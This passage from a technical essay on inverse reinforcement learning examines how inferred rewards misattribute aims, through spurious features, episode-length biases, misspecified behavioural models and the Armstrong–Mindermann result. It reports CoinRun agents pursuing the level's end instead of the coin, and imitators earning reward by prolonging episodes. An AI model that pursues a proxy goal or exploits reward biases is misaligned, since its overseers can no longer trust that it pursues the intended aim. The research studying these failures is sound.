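| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| An earlier method of designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| One policy imitating experts across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
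| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Choosing environments actively helped most when the differences were uneven, because the observer could concentrate on the most informative environments. The best results came from choosing actively from the start, without the initial cycling that the proof requires.

With only one environment to learn from, IRL did worse than behavioural cloning. A reward transfers better than a policy only if it separates the agent's preferences from the environment's dynamics. One environment wasn't enough to separate the two here, where the learned reward could depend freely on both states and actions. GAIL did worst of all. The researchers trained new policies on its learned reward, but its discriminator isn't suited to that use. They didn't test AIRL, so the table doesn't show how well its state-only rewards would do.

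The fifth method in the table learns a single policy from demonstrations in varied environments, without inferring a reward. It did fairly well when the differences between environments were even. This fits Rawat and Rust's observation that economic models that don't infer preferences can still forecast the effects of some policy changes if similar changes have happened often enough before. An observer needs to infer a reward mainly for changes that have no close precedent.

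The guarantee assumes that the agent is soft-optimal at a known temperature and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. These assumptions rarely hold exactly outside a simulation. If the agent's behaviour falls short of soft-optimality, the bound grows in proportion to the shortfall. The experiments used only small problems that a computer can solve exactly.

In a second experiment, the observer could choose from 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls and three goals of different value. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when cycling. It often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any of the goals. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal agent wanders at random, which shows that it places equal value on all the squares it can reach.

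## Side effects, correlated features and training artefacts mistaken for aims

A discriminator can use any difference between the agent's recordings and the copy's to tell them apart. Some differences reflect what the agent wants, but others come from the camera, the weather or when the recording stopped. An observer who infers the agent's aims from the discriminator may therefore conclude that the agent wants things it has never noticed.

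### Irrelevant differences

Suppose each record contains something that bears on the agent's aim, x, and something that doesn't, z. The log-odds of the best possible discriminator then split into two parts:

log D − log(1 − D) = log[p_E(x)/p_π(x)] + log[p_E(z|x)/p_π(z|x)]

Here p_E gives the probabilities in the agent's recordings and p_π those in the copy's. As the copy gets better at the task, the first part shrinks towards zero, so the discriminator relies more and more on the second.

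Suppose the neighbour filmed the commuter during a month when it rained every morning, but the copy drives in a simulator where it rains every other morning. On a dry morning, the best discriminator assigns zero probability to the trip being hers, whichever road the copy takes, so the copy learns nothing about roads. On a wet morning, the log-odds for both roads rise by log 2, or 0.69. Someone who reads these numbers as preferences will wrongly conclude that the commuter loves rain.

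The copy can't control the rain, but it may be able to control other irrelevant features. If the commuter's radio comes on with the engine, and the copy has a switch for it, the copy will learn to drive with the radio on. AIRL's trained reward approaches the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities, so it will penalise leaving the radio off very heavily. The observer will infer that the commuter strongly likes music, even though she may not be listening to it.

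### Robot arms and extra blocks

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that discriminators pick up irrelevant features in practice. They collected 100 demonstrations of each task from people steering a simulated robot arm by remote control. The discriminator judged single moments, mainly from camera images, and the copy's reward was −log(1 − D), as in GAIL. In one task the arm has to lift a red block, and the copy scores a point for every step on which it has done so, up to 200. A harder version adds a blue and a green block to the table that are irrelevant to the task.

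With the extra blocks present, the ordinary discriminator separated the two sets of images perfectly by memorising where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. The copy did much better when the researchers started its training episodes from those same positions, so that the discriminator could no longer use them to identify the copy. The discriminator also gave the original demonstrations probabilities close to 1 of coming from the operators, but gave 25 newly collected demonstrations less than 0.5. If we took these probabilities as a measure of the operators' aims, we would conclude that the operators wanted the blocks to start in one of 100 particular arrangements.

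General measures against memorising can't reliably prevent this, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to classify whether the red one is in the air. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, but it failed when there were extra blocks.

Two other remedies worked better. Early stopping ends the copy's episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the copy's data, so the discriminator can keep treating success as a sign of the operators. The full method, TRAIL, adds a constraint based on the first ten images of every episode. The arm has hardly done anything by then, so any difference between the operators' images and the copy's should be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator's accuracy on these images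 is at least one half, training reverses its objective for them, so that it unlearns whatever differences it was using to tell them apart.

The table gives the approximate best average score each method reached in its first 12 hours of training. "Distorted images" means the researchers randomly changed the brightness, cropping and so on to make memorising harder.

| Method | Red block only | With two extra blocks |
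|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping, distorted images | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL, distorted images | 155 | 180 |
| GAIL with early stopping, original images | 115 | 5 |
| TRAIL, original images | 165 | 10 |

TRAIL solved the harder task, but only in combination with the distorted images. It also assumes that the opening images contain nothing about the operators' aims. Results got worse when the researchers used more than the first 20 images, presumably because the arm had begun the task by then. The assumption would also fail if the operators had arranged the blocks themselves before starting, since the arrangement could be part of what they wanted.

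An imitator's partial success is weak evidence that its discriminator has learned the right aim. Żołna and colleagues trained some imitators with a fixed reward of 1 for every image from the demonstrations and 0 for every image from the imitator. This reward doesn't distinguish good lifting from bad, but these imitators still reached about half of TRAIL's score when only the red block was present. This was probably because the learning algorithm replayed demonstrations alongside the imitator's own experience.

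Another approach is to remove irrelevant features from the discriminator's input. In an experiment in *SeMAIL* (2023), a simulated cheetah learns to run by imitating recordings of an expert with different video backgrounds. An earlier method kept the whole image, and its discriminator gave the learner a probability near 0 of being the expert. With SeMAIL, which filters out the background, the probability was close to 0.5, and the learner got useful guidance. The filter must keep everything the expert responds to. If the expert had been running towards something in the background, someone using the filtered recordings would infer only that it liked to run.

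### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The formula that turns D into a reward can create an apparent aim by itself. Many tasks end when some event occurs, such as a robot falling over, and implementations usually give no reward after that. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that −log(1 − D) is never negative, so the copy can increase its total reward by prolonging the episode, even when it behaves nothing like the agent. The alternative reward, log D, is never positive, so the copy does better by ending the episode early. The effect is easiest to see when the discriminator has no information and D is 1/2 at every step, because the total reward then depends only on the episode's length.

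| Reward formula | One step | 100 steps, without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), common in GAIL | +0.693 | +69.3 |
| log D | −0.693 | −69.3 |
| log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL | 0 | 0 |

Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They used no demonstrations and fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5, so the reward −log(1 − D) was 0.693 at every step. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. The discriminator had learned nothing, and the robot stayed up only because each extra step earned more reward. Someone watching it hop might still think the discriminator had learned that the expert wanted to stay upright.

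The same formula does harm when the agent wants to finish quickly. In an example from the paper, an agent goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. A copy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the agent's and the copy's moves, so the best discriminator gives it a D of 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the agent's moves and a quarter of the copy's, so its D is 2/3. The agent never moves from 2 back to 1, so that move has a D of 0.

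The rewards are then 0.693 for moving from 1 to 2, 1.099 for moving to the goal and 0 for moving back. The paper prints the first two as base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the argument. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The loop earns more at any discount factor above about 0.73, even though the discriminator tells these two routes apart as well as possible.

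Kostrikov and colleagues saw a similar failure with a simulated arm that had to reach for a block, or push one, in as few steps as possible. The agent trained with this reward completely failed to imitate the human demonstrators, even with 600 demonstrations.

AIRL's formula gives zero reward when the discriminator's output, D, is 1/2, but it can still favour short episodes early in training. At that stage the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained imitator from the demonstrator, so most steps earn a negative reward, and the imitator can learn to end the episode to avoid further penalties.

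To remove the incentive to delay the end of an episode, the observer can treat the end as an absorbing state, which the process enters and never leaves, and learn a reward for it like any other state. If the discriminator's output D is 1/2 there too, the imitating agent keeps earning 0.693 per step after the episode ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its discounted total is 69.3 whenever the episode ends, so it has no reason to delay. The observer must know which recordings ended because the task was over and which were cut off.

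### When a constant matters

Many identification results say that an observer can recover a reward "up to a constant". Adding c to the reward for every step changes the total for an episode of T steps by

c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

If all episodes have the same length, or never end, this amount is the same for every policy and the constant is harmless. If the agent can influence the episode length T, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short episodes.

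The agent in the three rooms gets a reward of 1 for each step in G. If someone adds a door out of S that ends the episode, an agent in S can get 4.74 by going back and forth between S and G, or 0 by leaving, so a strictly optimal agent stays. An observer might infer a reward of 0 in G and −1 in the other two rooms. This is the true reward minus 1, which counts as a complete success in the identification theorems. But under the inferred reward, going back and forth is worth −5.26 and leaving is worth −1, so an agent trained on it leaves through the door at once.

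Any constant below about −0.53 has this effect, and the observer can't rule out such constants using recordings made before the rooms were changed. The observer has to see what the agent does when it can end the episode, or know from another source how much the agent values ending it.

### How much the settings matter

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, measured how strongly results depend on such decisions. They trained more than 500,000 imitating agents on ten simulated tasks, varied more than 50 settings, and scored each agent by the task's true reward.

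In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other reward formulas when the researchers left out the absorbing state, but the advantage disappeared when they included it. They suspect that much of the learning came from the bias in the reward rather than from imitation. Rescaling the inputs to a common range, a routine step, often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task.

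The best settings also depended on whether the demonstrations came from people or trained policies. With an absorbing state, AIRL's formula worked best for imitating trained policies, while −log(1 − D) worked best for imitating people. Giving the discriminator actions as well as states usually helped when imitating trained policies but hurt when imitating people.

Orsini and colleagues suggest that the result about actions arose because the human demonstrators stopped when they thought they had finished, while every copy had to continue for exactly 200 steps. This rule of the simulator might force a copy to make the same movement at a different speed, and a discriminator that is given actions can detect the difference. The explanation is tentative because the researchers had human data for only two tasks, but nearly all the tests of AIRL described so far used demonstrations from trained policies.

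The study measured how well the copies performed, not how much the learned rewards varied. Orsini and colleagues could tell which settings worked because every task had a true reward. An observer of a real agent has no true reward to check against, and two observers who use different settings on the same recordings might attribute different aims to the agent.

### The coin and the end of the level

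Even with perfect training, the agent's aim may always occur together with something else in the record. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. They then put the coin in random places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level and ran on to the end.

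An observer who saw only the training levels couldn't have told whether the agent was trying to get the coin or reach the end, because a reward for either explains every recorded move equally well. Asking the designers what they had rewarded would have misled the observer, since they had rewarded getting the coin but the agent had learned to reach the end.

Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't after the coin, but the agent may be heading for the wall or the end of the level, or it may just have a tendency to run right. To distinguish these possibilities, the observer would have to put walls in other places or build a level that runs from right to left. The observer therefore has to think of the right alternatives beforehand.

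Designers can prevent the problem by varying the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the later replication, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the trained agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent can also learn to pursue the coin if it continues training on the changed levels, even without any information about rewards there. All these methods change what the agent pursues, so an observer who wants to learn what a finished agent pursues has to find or create situations that separate the coin from the end of the level.

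### Intervening on each outcome

A smoker may know that smoking damages her lungs as well as giving her pleasure, but that doesn't make the damage one of her aims. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, takes it as a basic requirement that agents don't intend every side effect they foresee. But a reward model fitted to the smoker's behaviour can't be used to distinguish her aim from the side effect, because she never gets one without the other. If the model gives one weight to pleasure and another to damage, only the sum of the weights affects how often it predicts she will smoke.

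Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, propose intervening on each outcome separately. They use a structural causal model, which gives each variable as a function of its causes, and represent the agent's choice as a function f(y), where y is the value that some later variable would have had without the agent's action. The observer has to find out which variable that is. If a smoker smokes for pleasure, blocking the pleasure will change how much she smokes, but preventing the lung damage will not. Compagno and Zennaro show that such interventions identify the variable in simple cases like this one, where a single action has two separate effects.

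The function f can be any deterministic rule, so the smoker doesn't have to be rational, or even soft-optimal. But Compagno and Zennaro assume that she knows what causes what, and that nothing important changes between when she assesses the situation and when she acts. The observer learns little from an intervention she doesn't know about. If a filter removed all the tar without her noticing, she would smoke as before even if she had been trying to harm herself.

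The direction of the change also matters. The table shows how often three soft-optimal smokers would smoke, with σ = 1 and a value of 0 for not smoking. In each case, pleasure and damage together are worth 2.

| Smoker | No intervention | Pleasure blocked | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks pleasure (2), indifferent to damage (0) | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| Seeks pleasure (3), dislikes damage (−1) | 88% | 27% | 95% |
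| Seeks damage (2), indifferent to pleasure (0) | 88% | 88% | 50% |

The smoker in the middle row responds to both interventions, but she doesn't smoke in order to damage her lungs. Preventing the damage makes her smoke more, because the damage was a drawback she had been tolerating. An observer who noted only which interventions had an effect would list lung damage among her aims.

Compagno and Zennaro's basic procedure becomes laborious when an action has many effects, because it tests every combination of them. Ten effects give 1,023 combinations. Confounding can also invalidate an inference about intentions. Compagno's earlier paper, *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024), distinguishes three kinds of confounding that can do this and explains how to control for them.

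### Low error and bad behaviour

Training a policy on a reward with a very small average error on the recorded behaviour can still lead to a large loss, so an observer who can't intervene can't assume that such a reward is close enough.

Suppose the commuter's 20-minute river road is 10 miles long and her 24-minute ring road is 12. She cares about time, and her true reward subtracts 1 point per minute. A model that instead subtracts 2 points per mile fits her choices between these roads exactly as well. She has also taken a 5-mile farm track, which takes 40 minutes, once in 1,000 trips. The model gives the track −10 when the true reward is −40, but because she took it only once, the model's average error over the 1,000 trips is only 0.03. A policy that maximises the learned reward takes the farm track every morning and arrives 20 minutes later than it would by the river road.

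For single decisions like this one, the policy's regret under the true reward has a simple bound:

regret ≤ (C* + Ĉ) ε

where ε is the average size of the error over the recorded trips. C* is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action and how often the data contain it, and Ĉ is the same ratio for the policy trained on the learned reward. The trained policy is at least as good as the best policy under the learned reward, so it can be worse under the true reward only because of errors on the actions that the two policies take. In the example, C* is about 1 and Ĉ is 1,000, so an average error of 0.03 allows a regret of up to about 30.

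Adversarial training gives some protection, because it lowers the reward for the farm track whenever the copy takes it more often than the commuter does. But if the council opens the track only after training ends, nothing corrects the reward.

A low classification error does not guarantee good behaviour either. The discriminator that memorised the block positions made no errors, but the agent trained with it performed badly.

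### Masking irrelevant features with a language model

The farm-track error would disappear if the model ignored miles, which don't matter to the commuter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses spoken or written instructions to identify what a model should ignore. In its example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the state. A demonstrator shows the robot a path and adds an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop. A language model, GPT-4o, then turns the instruction into a mask m, with m_j = 1 if it classifies the jth number as relevant and 0 otherwise.

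Training uses maximum entropy IRL without a discriminator, and adds a penalty for each state s:

Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|

The penalty is zero if the reward doesn't respond to anything the mask marks as irrelevant. The penalty only discourages such responses, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still override a mistaken mask. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting the numbers marked as irrelevant to zero. This worked poorly with the language model's masks, probably because the reward model couldn't recover information that a mask had wrongly removed.

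Masked IRL tested each learned reward in simulation by using it to predict which of two paths a simulated person would prefer. A baseline that received the instructions but no masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Masked IRL.

When the instructions were clear, the masks included every relevant number, and about 79 per cent of the numbers they marked as relevant really were. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", these figures fell to 91 and 53 per cent respectively. Hwang and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare each demonstration with the shortest path and rewrite the instruction to explain the difference. With the rewritten instructions, about 71 per cent of the marked numbers were relevant, but the masks included only 88 per cent of the relevant numbers. The paper wrongly describes this as an improvement on all measures. The drop from 91 to 88 per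 cent is important because when a mask leaves out something relevant, the penalty trains the reward to ignore something the person cares about.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, covering 50 preferences. The experiment then used each learned reward to pick the best path from a set of test paths. Masked IRL reduced average regret by about 45 per cent compared with the baseline when it used the language model's masks, and by 59 per cent with correct masks. Lower regret is more useful evidence than low error on the demonstrations, but picking from a fixed set is a mild test because a policy free to make any movement would have more chances to exploit mistakes in the reward.

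Masked IRL needs a state that someone has already divided into meaningful parts, and an agent that can truthfully say what matters to it. If the commuter tells her neighbour that she only wants to get to work quickly, the mask will mark the river as irrelevant. If she also enjoys the view, the penalty will push the reward model towards explaining her route by travel time alone.

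## Mistakes, false beliefs and hidden circumstances mistaken for preferences

Adversarial IRL, like most other IRL methods, assumes that the agent is soft-optimal for its reward and chooses its actions using the true dynamics and a discount factor that the observer knows. AIRL can train just as well when this assumption is false, because the discriminator only compares the agent's behaviour with that of the learned copy. The copy can match the agent whatever led the agent to act as it does, and f still approaches log π, the logarithm of the agent's policy. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the assumption is true. The error arises afterwards, when the observer interprets log π as the advantages of a rational, well-informed agent.

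### One policy, opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They describe the agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore includes all the agent's skill, habits and biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π exactly and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

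Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. The proof is trivial, but the observer can also find pairs that look less contrived. The three-room agent, which goes left to G on 71 per cent of its visits to S, fits each of these accounts:

| Account | Reward for being in G | How the agent chooses | Goes left | Goes left after the doors swap |
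|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | Better actions more often | 71% | 29% |
| Anti-rational | −1 | Worse actions more often | 71% | 29% |
| No preference | 0 | By a fixed rule | 71% | Whatever the rule specifies |

Watching the agent in more environments can identify its reward if it is soft-optimal, but doesn't help here. The anti-rational agent behaves like the rational one in every environment, and the fixed rule can include a separate policy for each one.

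Suppose a machine chooses doors on the agent's behalf. Always choosing G is the best policy if the agent is rational and the worst if it is anti-rational. For any policy, the loss under R and the loss under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one loss is at least half the gap. In the three rooms, the gap is 4.74 for an agent starting in S. A machine that can't rule out either account therefore risks losing at least 2.37, whatever policy it follows. Armstrong and Mindermann derive the general form of this bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals.

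### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right account

The anti-rational account seems needlessly complicated, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore needs only a few more lines to produce π, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
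2. A few lines are also enough to turn a program for π into a pair. One can give a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for the others, with a planner that always grabs the largest immediate reward. One can reverse the signs of both. Or one can set the reward to zero and let the planner output π.
3. These artificial pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Reversing the signs of the true planner and the true reward takes only a few lines as well, so the true account and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

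How many lines each operation takes depends on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language invented to have a single symbol for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages in which all these operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones.

They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the artificial ones. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the planner would have to include the size of the effect for each. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so picking one decomposition adds information that isn't in the policy. These are reasonable grounds for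 the conjecture but don't prove it.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, since the sign reversal already shows that simplicity can't distinguish what an agent wants from the opposite. If the conjecture is true, the problem is worse, because choosing by simplicity would then favour the artificial accounts over the true one.

### What the observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless, since people do it all the time and often agree. They explain this by the "normative assumptions" people share, which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An observer can't get these from behaviour alone. AIRL makes a very strong one, that the agent is soft-optimal. A much weaker assumption, that the agent gets more of what it wants than it would by acting at random, is enough to rule out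 the anti-rational account of the three rooms, though it doesn't show how much the agent likes G.

An observer who knows which mistakes an agent makes can include them in the behavioural model. Suppose a soft-optimal agent can choose between a prize worth 1 after one step and a prize worth 3 after three steps. The agent is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the prizes are worth 0.5 and 0.375 to it now, and it picks the early one 53 per cent of the time. An observer who knows that the early prize is worth 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the late prize is worth 1.06. A machine that used this estimate and a discount factor of 0.9 to choose the better prize would always take the early one, although the late one is worth three times as much. With the right discount factor, the observer recovers the value of 3 from the same choices.

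Usually the observer doesn't know the agent's exact bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from similar tasks, and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). Armstrong and Mindermann describe one attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and then adapts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. This starting point is itself a normative assumption, because it leads the search towards explanations in which the agent is nearly rational.

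### False beliefs

An agent can also reason well from false beliefs. Suppose the three-room agent still wants to be in G but wrongly thinks that the doors in S are swapped. It goes right 71 per cent of the time, expecting to reach G, and arrives in W. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the layout, and who looks for a reward that depends only on the room, will infer that W is worth exactly 1 more than G, when the agent actually values G at exactly 1 more than W.

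In general, let q be the probability that a door in S leads where it should, with left leading to G and right to W, and let q̂ be the probability that the agent believes. The observer then infers

inferred preference for G = true preference for G × (2q̂ − 1)/(2q − 1)

The table gives some examples for an agent whose true preference for G over W is 1.

| Doors work properly | The agent believes they do | Inferred preference for G |
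|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 |
| Always | Half the time | 0 |
| Always | Never | −1 |
| 70% of the time | 84% of the time | 1.7 |

An agent that is ignorant about the doors looks indifferent between the rooms, while an overconfident agent seems to have a stronger preference than it really has, as in the last row. Hong and colleagues note that people often overestimate their control over random events, a bias psychologists call the illusion of control.

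A second environment can make the mistake harder to notice. If someone swaps the doors and the agent again believes the opposite of the truth, it will go left, into W, 71 per cent of the time. The observer sees the agent choose W in both layouts and becomes more confident in the wrong answer. If the agent doesn't notice the swap, it will keep going right, and the observer may conclude that it likes the right door.

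According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning an agent's beliefs about the dynamics from its behaviour can make the inferred reward more accurate. The three rooms show why this needs extra information. The log-odds of choosing the left door are γ(2q̂ − 1) times the preference for G, so the observer can infer only the product of a belief and a preference. This product is the same for an agent that likes G and thinks the doors are swapped as for one that likes W and knows the layout.

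An observer can use a known reward to tell the two apart. If the observer gives the mistaken agent an extra reward of 1 for each step in G, the agent will go right, and so end up in W, on 86 per cent of its visits to S instead of 71. Rewarding G makes the agent go to W more often, so either its belief or its planning must be wrong. An agent that really preferred W by 1 and knew the layout would become indifferent. This test assumes that the agent wants the extra reward, which is again a normative assumption.

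Evans and Steinhardt, writing on the Alignment Forum, say IRL can go wrong when it fails to account for missing information or long-term plans. Suppose the commuter's river road takes 20 minutes, except on one morning in ten, when a queue at the bridge makes it 30. She listens to the traffic news and always takes the faster road, which on those mornings is the 24-minute ring road. A neighbour who doesn't know about the news compares the river road's average of 21 minutes with 24 and sees her take what seems to be the slower road one morning in ten. Fitting the soft-optimal model to these choices gives a reward of −0.73 per minute. If one road were always a minute slower than the other, the fitted model would predict that she takes it on about a third of mornings, when in fact she never would.

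The opposite error occurs if the neighbour can see the queue from a window and the commuter hasn't heard about it. She drives into it, and the neighbour infers that she likes the river road enough to give up six minutes.

When the record of behaviour is too short, an observer may mistake a step in a long-term plan for a preference. The commuter might dislike a course but spend two evenings a week on it because it will qualify her for a better job in two years. After watching her for only a month, the neighbour would see her attend the course but not get the job, and might conclude that she enjoys the course.

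### Which errors each behavioural model tolerates

Since no behavioural model of a person is exactly right, an observer needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question for the case of unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. An error is harmless under a given standard if the inferred reward always meets that standard despite the error.

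| Behavioural model | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is strictly optimal | None | None, and it can fail even without errors |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| The agent maximises causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

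Here, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the ordinary value of acting optimally afterwards. The causal-entropy model, which AIRL relies on, uses soft values instead. A wrong temperature or entropy weight multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number, so their order doesn't change. Skalse repeats the causal-entropy result in later work.

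The difference between the two standards matters for a driver whose three possible roads take 20, 24 and 40 minutes. She takes the fastest on 90 per cent of mornings and each of the others on 5 per cent. The Boltzmann model correctly ranks the fastest road as best but wrongly assigns the other two equal value. These values are good enough for planning her usual trip, but not for advising her when the fastest road is closed.

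Small differences between models of an agent can also change which option appears best. For example, a driver can choose among three routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Those two are equally good, and each is better than the third by 0.3. A Boltzmann-rational driver takes the shared turn 57 per cent of the time, so takes each of its routes 29 per cent of the time and the third route 43 per cent. Under the causal-entropy model, these frequencies imply that the third route is better by 0.39. Both models describe a sensible, slightly noisy driver, but an observer who applies the causal-entropy model to this one would recommend the worst route.

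None of the three models tolerates wrong dynamics or a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for any model whose predicted behaviour depends only on the features of the reward that affect the ranking of policies. They were surprised by the result for discount factors, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. There are exceptions when the observer knows a lot about the reward in advance. For example, if the observer knows that the three-room agent's reward depends only on the room, assuming the wrong discount factor changes how much better G appears but not which room appears better.

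These results concern exact agreement, and the paper leaves open whether a nearly correct discount factor gives a nearly correct reward. Its sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far apart two rewards are and finds that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

For example, suppose the doors in the three rooms work properly 51 per cent of the time, but the agent believes they work 49 per cent of the time. By the formula above, the observer again infers a preference of −1 for G instead of +1, although the agent's belief is off by only two percentage points.

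### When a small error stays small

Hong and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, although their first result is also negative. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two agree. They prove that if actions vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any finite dataset there is an agent whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

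The proof adds narrow spikes to the agent's policy at exactly the recorded actions. In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. A person with θ near 0 prefers low numbers but overvalues a tiny region around 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, the observer concludes that θ is near 1. The spike is so narrow that the person would hardly ever choose a number inside it, so this dataset is very atypical. Hong and colleagues reasonably regard this case as contrived.

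Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters vary. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

With unlimited data, the observer picks the parameters under which the model fits best. The true parameters can fit worse than these by no more than the divergence between the agent and the model. Since the fit worsens with distance from the best parameters, at a rate set by c, the true parameters can't be far from them.

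This result is consistent with the pessimistic one because of the constant c. The table shows the bound for the two mistaken agents, assuming the observer knows that the preference for G lies between −1 and 1. It counts only choices in S, because choices in the other rooms don't depend on that preference.

| | Doors always work, agent believes they never do | Doors work 51% of the time, agent believes 49% |
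|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.38 | 0.00016 |
| 2/c | 12 | 24,700 |
| Bound on squared error | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Actual squared error | 4 | 4 |

In the nearly random rooms, the agent's preference hardly affects its behaviour, so c is tiny. A very small error in the behavioural model can then hide a reversed preference, even though the effect of the error is linear. The same happens with agents that rarely make mistakes, because making a large reward larger barely changes their choices. For the commuter's 20- and 24-minute roads, c is about 50 times smaller if her reward might be as strong as −2 per minute than if the limit is −1.

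Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single set of parameters. An AIRL reward that depends freely on states and actions doesn't satisfy this assumption, and c is zero for changes that only add shaping to the reward. Even a simple reward can violate the curvature condition. In one of the paper's examples, moving up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

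Two further results bound the KL divergence when the agent has false beliefs about the dynamics or is too impatient. Both bounds are linear in the size of the bias, but they can be very loose. For the agent that believes the doors are swapped, the bound is 800, while the actual divergence is 0.38.

In experiments, Hong and colleagues found that the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the behavioural model. They used small grids in which an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous path to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to infer the goal's value. Agents that underestimated the chance of slipping favoured the goal, and impatient agents favoured the waypoint. The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad whose location the observer has to infer.

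They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They then changed the observer's model of the player in steps, from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy, and the estimate of the pad's position improved as they did so. This is encouraging, but they improved the model by mixing in the imitation policy, which an observer wouldn't have. Each of these experiments also had only one unknown number in the reward, so they don't test how a neural-network reward would respond to the same biases.

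### A known aim and an unpredictable choice

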